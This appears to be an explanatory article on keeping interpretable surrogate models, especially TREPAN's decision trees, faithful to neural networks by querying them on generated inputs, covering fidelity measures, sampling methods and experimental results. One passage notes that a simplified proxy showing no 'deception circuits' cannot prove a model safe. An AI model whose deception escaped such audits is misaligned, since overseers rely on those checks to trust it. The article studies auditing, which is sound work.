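# Querying a neural network on new inputs to keep an interpretable surrogate faithful beyond the training data

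## What does it mean for a simple model to agree with a network?

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one, usually a trained neural network, which is called the target network here. People fit surrogates because they can read a surrogate from top to bottom but cannot read the network. For example, a lender may need a credit model that a regulator can follow, or an auditor may want to know whether a medical model relies on something it should not. In both cases, the surrogate is useful only where its outputs match the network's. A match on the data at hand is weaker evidence than it looks, but a trained network returns an output for any input in the right format, so whoever fits the surrogate can also compare the two models on inputs outside that data.

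A neural network consists of many small units. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and constants, after which the network is a fixed function $f$. If its units are ReLUs, $f$ consists of flat pieces, called linear regions, joined at creases. Even a small network may have a thousand weights, and no single weight means much on its own.

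The standard surrogate is a decision tree. It starts with a test on one feature of the input, such as whether income exceeds some threshold, and each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) note in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that every path from the top to a leaf can be rewritten as an if-then rule, and they describe approximation by a single tree as a very widespread way of explaining opaque models. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations, implements the usual recipe in a few lines of code. The code trains the network, runs it over the training inputs, replaces the true labels with the network's outputs, and fits a tree of depth three to the relabeled data.

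The inputs in that recipe need not come from the training data. Craven and Shavlik built their algorithm TREPAN on this observation in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The network serves as an oracle, which means it supplies answers during fitting. Each input submitted to it is a query, and the queries come from the query distribution. Not everyone can query a network at will. Guidotti and colleagues listed whether one can do so with a black box among the open variants of the problem, but left it out of their survey because they found too little literature on it.

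### Fidelity depends on a distribution

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate $g$ matches the network $f$. For a network that outputs classes, it is the probability that the two outputs coincide on an input $x$ drawn from a distribution $P$:

$$F_P(g,f)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\,[\,g(x)=f(x)\,]$$

In practice, researchers measure agreement by counting how often the two models' outputs match on a sample of inputs. Craven and Shavlik count matches on held-out test examples, whereas Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, count mismatches on a large uniform sample of the region of interest. Both are measures of fidelity, but they can differ widely for the same pair of models.

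With numerical outputs, exact coincidence is too much to hope for. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, averages the squared gap instead, and many papers then divide by the variance of the network's outputs to get a score called $R^2$:

$$D_P(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[(g(x)-f(x))^2\big],\qquad R^2=1-\frac{D_P(g,f)}{\mathrm{Var}_{x\sim P}(f(x))}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the surrogate matches the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant equal to the network's average output. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates of clinical models using only queries. The target with the lowest mean $R^2$, a neural network, had a mean of 0.923.

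Since fidelity is an average over $P$, a region with little weight under $P$ hardly affects it. Burger shows this with surrogates that each describe a small network around one chosen input near the network's decision boundary. Only 4.3% of the evaluation inputs were within a distance of 0.3 of the chosen input. The mean squared gap was 0.109 on those inputs and 0.054 over all evaluation inputs. The overall score was correct, but it mostly reflected inputs outside the region the surrogates were meant to explain. In *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2019) report a wider difference between two sets of inputs. Their copy of a loan-default network, itself a simpler network, disagreed with the original on 4.2% of synthetic inputs and 45% of the training data.

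The region of agreement is the set of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same output or, for numerical outputs, outputs within a stated tolerance. Unlike a fidelity score, it does not depend on $P$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a global surrogate as an approximation across the entire feature space, so the aim is for the region of agreement to cover that whole space. A fidelity score gives only the share of $P$ that lies inside the region. If the inputs in use follow a different distribution from those used to fit or test the surrogate (a distribution shift), its fidelity can drop even though neither model has changed.

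### Fidelity is not accuracy

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's, so a faithful surrogate also reproduces the network's mistakes. Its accuracy is how closely its outputs match the truth. A surrogate with high fidelity can still be less accurate than an equally simple model fitted directly to the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, with an $R^2$ of 0.87 against the real costs. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs had an $R^2$ of 0.92 against those outputs but only 0.67 against the real costs, while a linear formula fitted directly to the data reached 0.78.

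Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the surrogate's purpose. When the network is only a means of building a readable model that will replace it, accuracy is the key measure, as *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* points out. Someone who wants to know what the network itself does needs fidelity, so a surrogate that improves on the network by departing from it is worse for that purpose.

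### Two features that are always equal

A simple model can agree with a network on all the training data and still disagree with it often elsewhere. For example, suppose a network takes two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and outputs yes exactly when $x_1+x_2>1$. It needs only one ReLU unit, which computes $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, and it outputs yes when the result is positive. In the training data the two features are always equal, as the readings of two thermometers in one room might be, and their common value $t$ is spread uniformly over 0 to 1.

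A tree with a single test that outputs yes when $x_1>0.5$ has 100% fidelity on the training data, because the network's condition there becomes $2t>1$, which is equivalent to the tree's condition, $t>0.5$. Adding more data of this kind, however much, would not lower the fidelity.

The training data, though, lie only on the diagonal of the unit square. Elsewhere in the square, the tree and the network disagree in two triangles. The first has corners at $(0.5,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. In it, $x_1$ is above 0.5 but the sum is below 1, so the tree outputs yes and the network outputs no. The second has corners at $(0,1)$, $(0.5,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, and the outputs are reversed. Each is a right triangle with legs of length one half, so its area is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac18$. Together they cover a quarter of the square, so fidelity on inputs drawn uniformly from the square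 is 75%.

A single query at $(0.9,0)$ exposes the problem. The sum is 0.9, so the network outputs no, while the tree outputs yes because 0.9 exceeds 0.5. Adding this answer to the tree learner's data may not fix the tree, however. The learner can switch to the test $x_2>0.5$, which fits the training data and the new answer equally well but still agrees with the network on only 75% of the square. A second query, at $(0,0.9)$, rules out that tree too.

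### The same thing with real houses

Eshbaugh ran a test of this sort on California Housing, a standard dataset for predicting house values. The network had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and was trained only on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution. The surrogate was a linear formula fitted to the network's outputs. Eshbaugh measured fidelity as the $R^2$ between the formula's outputs and the network's, which the paper calls the linearity score $\lambda$, for the middle group and for the two tails excluded from training. The errors below are root-mean-square errors against the true house values.

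| Homes, by income | Fidelity score $\lambda$ | Network's error | Surrogate's error minus network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 ± 0.033 | 0.548 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | −0.086 |

Among the lowest-income homes, the fidelity score falls to less than half its value in the middle group. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this drop, because the surrogate's error against the true values is slightly smaller there than in the middle group (0.676 against 0.718). Among the highest-income homes, the shift did not reduce fidelity. The network predicted these homes poorly, and the surrogate's predictions were nearer the true values, though no closer to the network's than before.

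The $R^2$ of 0.289 means that the formula misses most of the variation in the network's outputs for low-income homes, but the gaps, in money, may be no larger there than in other groups. $R^2$ divides by the variance of the network's outputs, so if those outputs vary little within a group, even modest gaps can produce a low score.

Simplified models of other kinds have the same weakness. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on sequences of balanced brackets. They then simplified the internals, for instance by keeping as few as four dimensions of the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. On bracket patterns that had occurred in training, the simplified version matched the original's predictions nearly 100%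 of the time. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version deviated considerably from it.

Even if a simple model agreed with a network on every output, that would not show that the two work the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a simplified proxy of a model and want to declare the model safe. They cannot conclude this from the proxy, because two models may compute the same output in different ways. More queries would not solve the problem, because fidelity measures agreement on outputs and queries only provide more outputs to compare.

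### Two causes of disagreement

If a surrogate differs from the network in some region because it was fitted without data from there, querying the network on inputs from that region can fix the disagreement. Queries won't fix it if no surrogate of that kind can match the network there.

Both can be worked out exactly in the two-feature example. If the tree is replaced with a linear rule that outputs yes when $a x_1+(1-a)x_2>0.5$, every value of $a$ fits the training data perfectly, because the left side equals $t$ on the diagonal. The network corresponds to $a=\tfrac12$, so the rule can match it everywhere, but the training data don't determine $a$. The query at $(0.9,0)$ limits $a$ to at most $\tfrac59$, and the query at $(0,0.9)$ limits it to at least $\tfrac49$. After these two queries, any remaining rule agrees with the network on at least 95% of the square.

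A tree with one test can agree with the network on at most 75% of the square. Moving the threshold away from 0.5 enlarges one triangle of disagreement by more than it shrinks the other, and more queries would not raise the limit. A bigger tree can do better. If it cuts the square into $m$ vertical strips of equal width and sets the best threshold on $x_2$ in each, it disagrees with the network on $1/(4m)$ of the square. Reaching 99% agreement takes 25 strips and 50 leaves. The tree then uses 50 rules to approximate one short sum, which removes much of the reason for having a surrogate.

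Unceta and colleagues saw both causes of disagreement in experiments that gave each copy a million random queries. On the energy-y1 dataset, they copied a neural network with logistic regression, a linear method, and the copy disagreed with the network on 23% of the training data. A decision tree built with the same number of queries disagreed on almost none, so the linear copy was too simple. On the high-dimensional musk-1 dataset, they copied a linear classifier with a decision tree, which disagreed on 46% of the training data even though its size was not limited. They attributed this to too few queries, but logistic regression came within 1% of the same classifier with the same number. The number of queries needed therefore depends on the surrogate as well as on the number of dimensions, so the two causes are not fully separate in practice.

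Eshbaugh attributes the drop among low-income homes to the second cause, that the network is too nonlinear there for a linear formula to fit. That may well be right, but if the formula was fitted only once, on middle incomes, as the design suggests, the first cause could also have contributed. An easy test is to query the network at many low-income homes, fit a new linear formula to those outputs alone, and score it on other low-income homes. If the score recovers, the old formula lacked data from this group, but if it stays near 0.289, a linear formula is too simple.

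### Where the extra inputs come from

The terms for choosing queries come from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner picks which examples to have labelled. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) distinguishes pool-based selection, which draws queries from a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs, from query synthesis, in which the learner generates new inputs. A pool of further readings from the two thermometers would never contain $(0.9,0)$, so only synthesis helps in that example.

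Query synthesis had a poor reputation when the oracle was a person. Settles recounts an experiment by Baum and Lang in which people had to label computer-generated images of handwritten characters, many of which contained no recognisable character. A network assigns a class even to these images, but whether the surrogate needs to match it there depends on the choice of $P$.

In active sampling, each new query depends on the answers so far. The queries can be drawn from a pool or synthesized. One version starts from two inputs with different outputs and keeps halving the distance between them. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (Unceta, Palacios and colleagues, 2019) uses this as a building block. In the example, the network outputs no at $(0.9,0)$ and yes at $(0.9,0.9)$, and a few halvings locate the point between them, at $x_2=0.1$, where the output changes.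 A more general approach is to look for inputs on which two surrogates of the same type disagree although both fit every answer received so far. Settles calls the set of such inputs the region of uncertainty. Before any query, the trees $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2>0.5$ are two such surrogates, and they disagree at $(0.9,0)$.

A surrogate that steers a vehicle or plays a game must also agree with the network in the states its own actions lead to. Each output affects the next input, so a small early error can take the surrogate to states the network would never reach on its own. Recordings of the network's runs would not contain those states, however many were collected. On-policy querying runs the surrogate, records the states it reaches, and queries the network for the action it would take in each.

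## How does TREPAN choose inputs to ask the network about?

Several early methods for extracting readable rules from a trained network tested candidate rules one at a time against the network's weights and kept those that matched its output in every case. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* gives the example of a network with five yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9. The network outputs yes when the total is positive. One valid rule is "yes if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false", because those three conditions bring the total to 1 and the other two inputs can't lower it. The condition on $x_5$ is necessary because the total could otherwise fall to −3.

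A rule can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so $n$ yes-or-no features allow $3^n$ rules. That is 243 rules for this network, over 14 million for 15 features and about $7\times10^{23}$ for 50. Some programs therefore limited the number of conditions in a rule, or tried only combinations that occurred in the training data. Trying only those combinations saves time, but the program can't learn anything about the others.

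Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem in which the network answers queries. Their algorithm relied on subset queries, as Craven (1996) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. A subset query is a question about whether the network puts every input in a specified region in one class. For a network with several layers, answering it is as hard as checking a rule.

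TREPAN, which followed in 1996, needs only the class the network predicts for each input, so it works with any classifier, whatever its internal design. It builds a decision tree instead of the rules that the 1994 algorithm built. Rules can leave parts of the input space uncovered, and those gaps are hard to find. Because a tree assigns a class to every input, TREPAN only has to find where the tree is wrong.

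### Growing the tree where it disagrees most

As usual, TREPAN first relabels the training data with the target network's outputs. It then grows the tree from a single leaf, the root, keeping unfinished leaves in a queue. For each leaf, it stores the training examples that reach it and the constraints an input must satisfy to get there, which are the results of the tests on the path from the root.

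The order of the queue depends on a score for each node $N$:

$$f(N)=\text{reach}(N)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(N)\big)$$

Here reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree matches the network. The score is therefore the estimated share of all inputs that reach the node and are classified differently by the tree and the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, where the tree matches the network on 90% of them, and 10% reach another, where it matches on 50%. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first.

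TREPAN stops growing its tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes (nodes that hold a test) to keep the tree readable. The order in which it expands leaves therefore affects where those tests go. Most tree learners can expand their leaves in any order because they continue until they run out of data.

### Topping up a node with queries

Each test in a tree divides the examples among its branches, so a learner with a fixed dataset has very little data for choosing the lower tests. After five even splits, 1,000 examples become about 31 per branch. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by querying the network for labels on new inputs. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 labelled inputs before choosing each test.

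For example, if 40 training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates 960 more inputs that satisfy the node's constraints and runs the network on them. The training data make up 4% of the sample, so the choice of test depends almost entirely on how TREPAN generates the other inputs.

In the thesis, Craven raised the minimum to 10,000 and the size limit to 31 internal nodes. A tree of that size has 63 nodes including its leaves, and this version queries the network at every new node to reach the minimum, so a single tree could take up to 630,000 queries. Neither minimum comes from a calculation of how many queries the task needs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents a later algorithm, TREPAC, that uses learning theory to estimate how much data is needed.

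### From a single test to an m-of-n test

To choose a test, TREPAN measures how well each candidate separates the network's classes. The usual measure starts from entropy, the uncertainty about the class of an input. If a share $q$ of the inputs at a node are yes, the entropy in bits is

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

Entropy is 1 when two classes are equally common and 0 when only one is present. The information gain of a test is the entropy at the node minus the average entropy of its branches, weighted by their sizes. The 1996 paper uses the gain ratio, which divides this gain by the entropy of the branch sizes.

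TREPAN then starts from the best single-feature test and builds an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions. In Craven and Shavlik's example, 2-of-{$a$, not $b$, $c$} is true when any two of the three conditions hold. Such tests can be much shorter than ordinary rules. Expressing "at least five of these ten conditions" would take 252 separate rules if each rule had to name five conditions. M-of-n tests also suit neural networks, because a unit that adds up equally weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold is itself an m-of-n test. Towell and Shavlik had earlier extracted rules of this form from networks by grouping similar weights.

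TREPAN grows the seed by adding one condition at a time, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one. For example, it can change 2-of-{$a$, $b$} to 2-of-{$a$, $b$, $c$}, which is easier to satisfy, or to 3-of-{$a$, $b$, $c$}, which is harder. In the paper, it makes the change that most improves the gain ratio and stops when no change improves it.

The search can go wrong at its first step. Suppose the network outputs yes when at least two of three features are false. "$x_1$ is true" and "$x_1$ is false" divide the inputs identically, so they have the same gain, but the search can reach the correct test only from the second. The thesis version therefore keeps two candidates during the search. It also uses plain information gain and rejects any added condition that does not significantly change how the test divides the inputs.

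According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022), m-of-n tests make TREPAN harder to use on high-dimensional problems. The sampling does not depend on these tests, though. The survey describes how Dancey and colleagues kept TREPAN's way of generating inputs and fitted a standard tree to the results.

### When a node has had enough queries

A node stays a leaf if TREPAN is confident that nearly all inputs reaching it belong to one class. Let $p$ be the true share of the most common class. TREPAN continues to query until the probability that $p$ is below $1-\varepsilon$ is less than $\delta$, and Craven and Shavlik set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.05. When every answer so far is the same, Craven's formula for the number of answers needed is

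$$n=\frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $z$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. Here $z$ is 1.645, so 52 identical answers are enough. The formula is an approximation and slightly too lenient. If 5% of the inputs belonged to another class, 52 queries would miss all of them about 7% of the time, and it takes 59 to bring that below 5%. This makes little difference at a node that already holds a thousand labelled inputs.

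A more serious limit is that $p$ is a share of the inputs TREPAN would generate at that node. If real inputs are distributed differently there, a leaf that passes the test can still predict a different class from the network for many of them.

### How TREPAN generates an input

TREPAN builds each query one feature at a time. For a feature with a few possible values, it counts how often each value occurs in the training data and draws values with those frequencies. For a continuous feature, it uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every training value and averages the curves:

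$$\hat f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\,e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2/(2\sigma^2)},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ are the training values and $\sigma$ is the width of each curve. Drawing from this estimate means picking a training value at random and adding noise of size $\sigma$. The noise is about 0.1 with 100 training examples and 0.01 with 10,000, which suits features scaled to roughly 0 to 1.

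The constraints then narrow these distributions. If the path to a node requires $x_1>0.4$, TREPAN draws $x_1$ only from the part of its distribution above 0.4. An input can pass an m-of-n test in several ways, so TREPAN picks conditions at random, favouring those already more likely to hold, and imposes them until the input passes.

In Craven's example, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is true half the time. The path requires $x_1>0.4$ and either $x_1<0.6$ or $x_2=\text{true}$, or both. Given $x_1>0.4$, the last two conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, so TREPAN imposes the first of them with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5. If it imposes the second, $x_2$ is true and $x_1$ can be anything from 0.4 to 1, such as 0.65.

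Craven describes the result as the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, but that is not quite right in this case. A quarter of the inputs that satisfy the path should meet both conditions, whereas the procedure produces a share of $\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac25$. Below an m-of-n test, the queries therefore include too many inputs that meet more conditions than the test requires. Drawing inputs without the constraints and discarding those that fail would remove the bias, but would be slow where few inputs pass.

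TREPAN also bars a feature from appearing in two m-of-n tests on the same path. Otherwise, finding an input that satisfies every test on the path could be computationally hard.

### When a node gets its own input model

Drawing the features separately ignores how they depend on one another. Older patients in the training data may have higher blood pressure, but a generated patient's age has no effect on the blood pressure drawn for them. The thesis version of TREPAN partly corrects this with local input models, which it estimates only from the training examples at each node. On the branch for patients over 60, for example, it draws blood pressures from a distribution estimated only from patients over 60.

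A local model rests on fewer examples, however, so TREPAN adopts one only if the examples at the node look different from those behind the model it already has, which comes from the nearest node above with a model of its own. It compares the two sets one feature at a time, leaving out any feature that a test on the path already constrains. For a feature with $v$ possible values, it computes a chi-squared statistic:

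$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{v}\frac{\left(\sqrt{m_B/m_A}\;m_A^i-\sqrt{m_A/m_B}\;m_B^i\right)^2}{m_A^i+m_B^i}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the sizes of the two sets, and $m_A^i$ and $m_B^i$ count the examples in each set with the $i$-th value. For a continuous feature, TREPAN uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each set that lies below a given value and takes the largest difference over all values.

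The node's 40 training examples might come from a training set of 400 patients. If half of the 400 smoke but 30 of the 40 do, the statistic is 9.1. Craven allows a 10% chance of a false alarm across all the features. If five features remain to be compared, each is allowed 2%, and the statistic must exceed 7.8. The node therefore gets its own model, and about 720 of its 960 queries describe smokers, up from 480 under the old model. With ten features to compare, the threshold would be 9.2 and the node would keep the old model.

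### Why sample near the data?

TREPAN draws queries that resemble real inputs, rather than sampling uniformly from all inputs that satisfy a node's constraints. Craven considers uniform sampling reasonable if the aim is equally high fidelity across the whole input space, but in many domains no small tree can match the network everywhere. A tree of 15 or 31 tests will disagree with the network somewhere, and Craven wants this to happen where inputs seldom occur. Craven therefore measures fidelity over a distribution $P$ close to that of real inputs.

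By default, TREPAN approximates that distribution by drawing a value for each feature separately. Craven also suggests querying the network on real, unlabelled inputs, such as uncharacterised DNA sequences or a robot's saved sensor readings.

### What independent sampling reveals about the two thermometers

The example of two thermometers that always agree shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. The network outputs yes when their readings add up to more than 1. With 100 training examples, TREPAN needs 900 queries at the root. It draws the two readings independently, so the queries cover the whole square almost evenly instead of only the diagonal. About 225 of them, or a quarter, fall where the test $x_1>0.5$ disagrees with the network.

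These answers change the tree. A second condition on $x_2$ adds nothing on the training data, because $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ there. On the queries, requiring $x_2>0.5$ as well as $x_1>0.5$ raises the gain ratio from 0.19 to 0.38, so TREPAN adds the condition. The network answers yes for all inputs that pass the new test, but also for a third of those that fail it, so the failing branch needs more tests.

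Craven's text and pseudocode differ on which examples TREPAN uses to choose candidate thresholds for numerical features. According to the text, TREPAN uses the training examples at the node and places thresholds halfway between neighbouring examples of different classes. In the failing branch, every training example is in the class "no", so there are no thresholds to try. If TREPAN instead follows the pseudocode, which also uses the queries to build the list of candidate tests, the tree can keep improving.

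Most of these queries describe rooms that do not exist. Two independent readings differ by more than 0.1 in 81% of cases, but the real thermometers always agree. TREPAN also counts the queries when it estimates reach, so it can use much of its small tree for such rooms.

Local input models would remove most of these queries, and with them most of what TREPAN could discover about the network from them. Suppose a version of TREPAN limited to single-feature tests, which Craven also ran, splits at $x_1>0.5$. The 50 or so training examples above 0.5 also have high values of $x_2$, so TREPAN gives that node its own model, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With the root's model, the network would output no on a quarter of the queries at this node. With the local model, it would do so on only about 15 in 1,000, all close to the point where both readings are 0.5. That is appropriate if the thermometers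 always agree in use, but if one of them might break, the local model has removed the queries that would show what the network does then.

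## Did TREPAN's generated queries make its trees more faithful?

Craven and Shavlik first tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, predicting the party of US House members from their votes, and recognizing two kinds of DNA, promoters (where the copying of a gene starts) and protein-coding DNA. They divided each dataset into ten parts, or four for the protein-coding task, and held out one part at a time. They trained a network on the rest, extracted a tree from the network, and measured fidelity as the percentage of held-out examples on which the tree and network agreed. Mean fidelity was 94.1% for heart disease, 95.9% for voting, 85.7% for promoters and 92.4% for protein coding, with trees that averaged 9 to 12 internal nodes.

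TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than those that C4.5, a standard tree learner, fitted directly to the data (81.8% versus 71.0% on heart disease). The queries may have contributed to this lead, but the comparison can't isolate their effect, because C4.5 also learned from the true labels instead of the network's outputs and used only single-feature tests. Another learner, ID2-of-3, uses m-of-n tests and reached 74.6%, so those tests alone don't explain the gap.

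### Removing one component at a time

In the thesis, Craven reran TREPAN with one component missing or changed. The thesis also added two tasks: assigning a stress to a letter in an English word, given the three letters on either side (NETtalk), and diagnosing faults in local telephone lines. The target for the telephone task was a set of twenty networks whose predictions were combined.

Three of the variants changed the queries. One used no generated queries and fitted the tree only to training inputs relabelled by the network. Another drew its queries uniformly from the inputs that can reach a node, ignoring how common they are. The third used a single input model for the whole tree, without the local models that TREPAN builds at some nodes. Craven plotted each variant's fidelity on held-out data against tree size, but gave a number only for the telephone result. In the table, the share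 of generated queries at the root follows from the size of each training set and the thesis version's minimum of 10,000 labelled inputs per node.

| Task | Fidelity of full TREPAN | Generated queries at the root | Fidelity without generated queries | Fidelity with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 96.0% | about 97% | clearly lower | considerably lower |
| NETtalk | 91.0% | about 50% | clearly lower | considerably lower |
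| Promoters | 89.1% | about 96% | clearly lower | no marked drop |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | none | about the same | no marked drop |
| Voting | 96.8% | about 96% | about the same | no marked drop |
| Telephone | 89.3% | about 75% | considerably higher (over 95%) | considerably lower |

The generated queries helped most clearly on the heart disease and promoters datasets, whose training sets have only about 270 and 420 examples. Without queries, a small tree could account for all the training data, and fidelity on held-out data often fell as the tree grew. The tree was fitting chance patterns in the small sample, which the network's answers to thousands of queries would have exposed.

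For protein coding, each training set has about 15,000 examples, more than the 10,000 that TREPAN requires, so TREPAN generates no queries at the root and relatively few just below. Craven says the large training sets are probably why removing the queries made little difference. That can't explain the similar result for voting, where a training set has about 390 examples, so a shortage of data does not guarantee that queries will help.

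Uniform sampling does badly on NETtalk partly because it makes *q* as common as *e*. Each promoter feature is one of four DNA bases. If the bases are about equally common, TREPAN's own input model is already close to uniform, which would explain why switching to uniform sampling mattered less for promoters.

The local input models made almost no difference on any task. The order in which TREPAN expands its leaves also made little difference, since trees grown one full level at a time were about as faithful as those grown in TREPAN's order. The m-of-n tests mattered more. On the promoters task, a tree with one such test agreed with the network more often than much larger trees of single-feature tests.

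### Why the queries hurt on the telephone task

Craven attributes the telephone result to TREPAN's input model, which does not adequately capture known dependencies among the features. Many of the queries therefore combine values that don't occur together on real lines.

The telephone data are proprietary and the thesis does not include a tree for them, but an invented case shows how such queries can lower fidelity. Suppose three measurements always agree on real lines, all high or all low equally often, and a fourth is unrelated to them. The network outputs "fault" if the three are all high, or if they disagree and the fourth is high. On real lines, a test on any one of the three always matches the network, while a test on the fourth matches it half the time.

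If TREPAN draws all four measurements independently, the three disagree in three quarters of the queries. A test on the fourth measurement then matches the network on 87.5% of queries, while a test on one of the three matches it on only 62.5%. If a quarter of the inputs at the root are real examples, as in the telephone task, the fourth measurement still matches more often, by 78% to 72%, so TREPAN tests it first. A tree with only that test agrees with the network on half of real lines, and TREPAN needs further tests to correct the errors.

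Local input models would not prevent this. There is only one model at the root, and splitting on the fourth measurement still leaves each of the other three high half the time. TREPAN compares features one at a time, so it would not build a new model after that split, even though the three always agree in the training data.

The results with uniform sampling fit Craven's explanation. The telephone trees were most faithful when fitted to real inputs alone, less faithful with TREPAN's input model, and least faithful with uniform sampling. But dependence among features can't fully explain the harm from unrealistic queries. Letters in English words depend strongly on one another, and so do the votes of party members, yet the queries helped on NETtalk and did no harm on voting. The harm must also depend on whether the network behaves differently on unrealistic queries than on real inputs.

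Craven also measured fidelity only on real inputs, so these experiments don't show whether the queries made the trees agree more often with the networks on combinations of values missing from the data.

### An elevator controller under new traffic

One of Craven's other experiments did test a tree under changed conditions. Crites and Barto had trained a network to control elevators in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. The network determines whether a car should stop at the next floor or continue, based on information such as which call buttons people have pressed and where the other cars are. They trained it for 60,000 simulated hours, with passengers travelling only downward.

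Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours of the same downward traffic and recorded 16,623 states with the action it chose in each. The tree that TREPAN extracted had four internal nodes. Craven then compared it with the network in new 30-hour runs under three traffic patterns:

| Traffic | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only, as in training | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down and twice as much up | 91.9% |

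Fidelity rose slightly under the new traffic, which is encouraging, but the rise may only reflect a larger share of easy states. The tree always outputs "continue" for a car heading up to any floor from 2 to 9. If the network also rarely stops such cars, upward traffic could raise fidelity by making these states more common. Craven doesn't report fidelity by direction of travel or how often the network chose to continue, so it is unclear whether this explains the rise, or how much better the tree did than a rule that always continues.

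The shift was also moderate because only the mix of passengers changed, while the building, cars and features stayed the same. The network also controlled the cars in every run, so the test leaves out any states that would arise only with a tree in control.

The experiment also provides little evidence about generated queries. After Craven set aside a tenth of the recorded states, about 15,000 remained, so TREPAN chose the first test without generating any queries. The experiment included no version of the tree fitted without queries for comparison.

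For each of the two actions, the network estimates a value that reflects how long passengers will have to wait, and it picks the action with the higher value. In a sample of states from the downward traffic, nearly all the disagreements between the tree and the network occurred where the two values were almost equal. By the network's estimates, then, these disagreements had little effect on waiting times. Craven suggests adding a third class, "either", for such states. The sample covers only the downward traffic, so it doesn't show whether the same is true under the other traffic patterns.

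Craven found something similar with a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The held-out data were the last 216 trading days of a nine-year record, so this was also a test on later data. On about 80% of those days, the tree agreed with the network on whether the rate would rise or fall. It reached that level with its first split, and further splits barely improved it. Many of the network's forecasts were close to zero, where a tiny difference turns a rise into a fall. Trading on the tree's forecasts nevertheless produced nearly the same profits and losses over time as trading on the network's.

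### Limitations and later work

Craven lists three main limitations. TREPAN can't describe a network's numerical outputs, only classes based on them. It sometimes finds no tree that is both small and faithful, as in the promoter task, where the networks give weight to many of the 57 features. It also lacks strong theoretical guarantees about how much computation a given level of fidelity requires. For tasks like the telephone task, Craven proposes replacing the input model with a Bayesian network, which explicitly represents how features depend on one another.

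Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec (1999) extended TREPAN in *Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks* by adding more heuristics for generating the artificial data and using fuzzy trees, in which an input can partly satisfy a test. In *X-TREPAN*, Karim and Zhou (2015) set out to extend it to networks with numerical outputs, but they reported their body fat results in four classes, from "toned" to "obese". They reported accuracy and not fidelity, so their comparison with TREPAN does not show which tree was closer to the network.

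To make the trees easier to understand, *Trepan Reloaded* (2019) uses an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they relate. Confalonieri (2021) tested these trees with human readers in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* and found them significantly more understandable than standard TREPAN trees, with little loss of fidelity.

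Some papers use the name TREPAN for a method without the generated queries. The version in *NN2Rules* (2022) fits a tree only to the training inputs, relabelled by the network. This is essentially the variant that did worse than TREPAN with queries on three of Craven's tasks and better on one, so a comparison with it shows little about TREPAN's queries.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites TREPAN as an early method. It distinguishes fidelity measured on samples from exact equivalence, which requires a surrogate to match its target on every input in the domain. Researchers can construct a single decision tree that computes exactly the same function as a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. TREPAN does not guarantee that its tree will match a neural network on every input.

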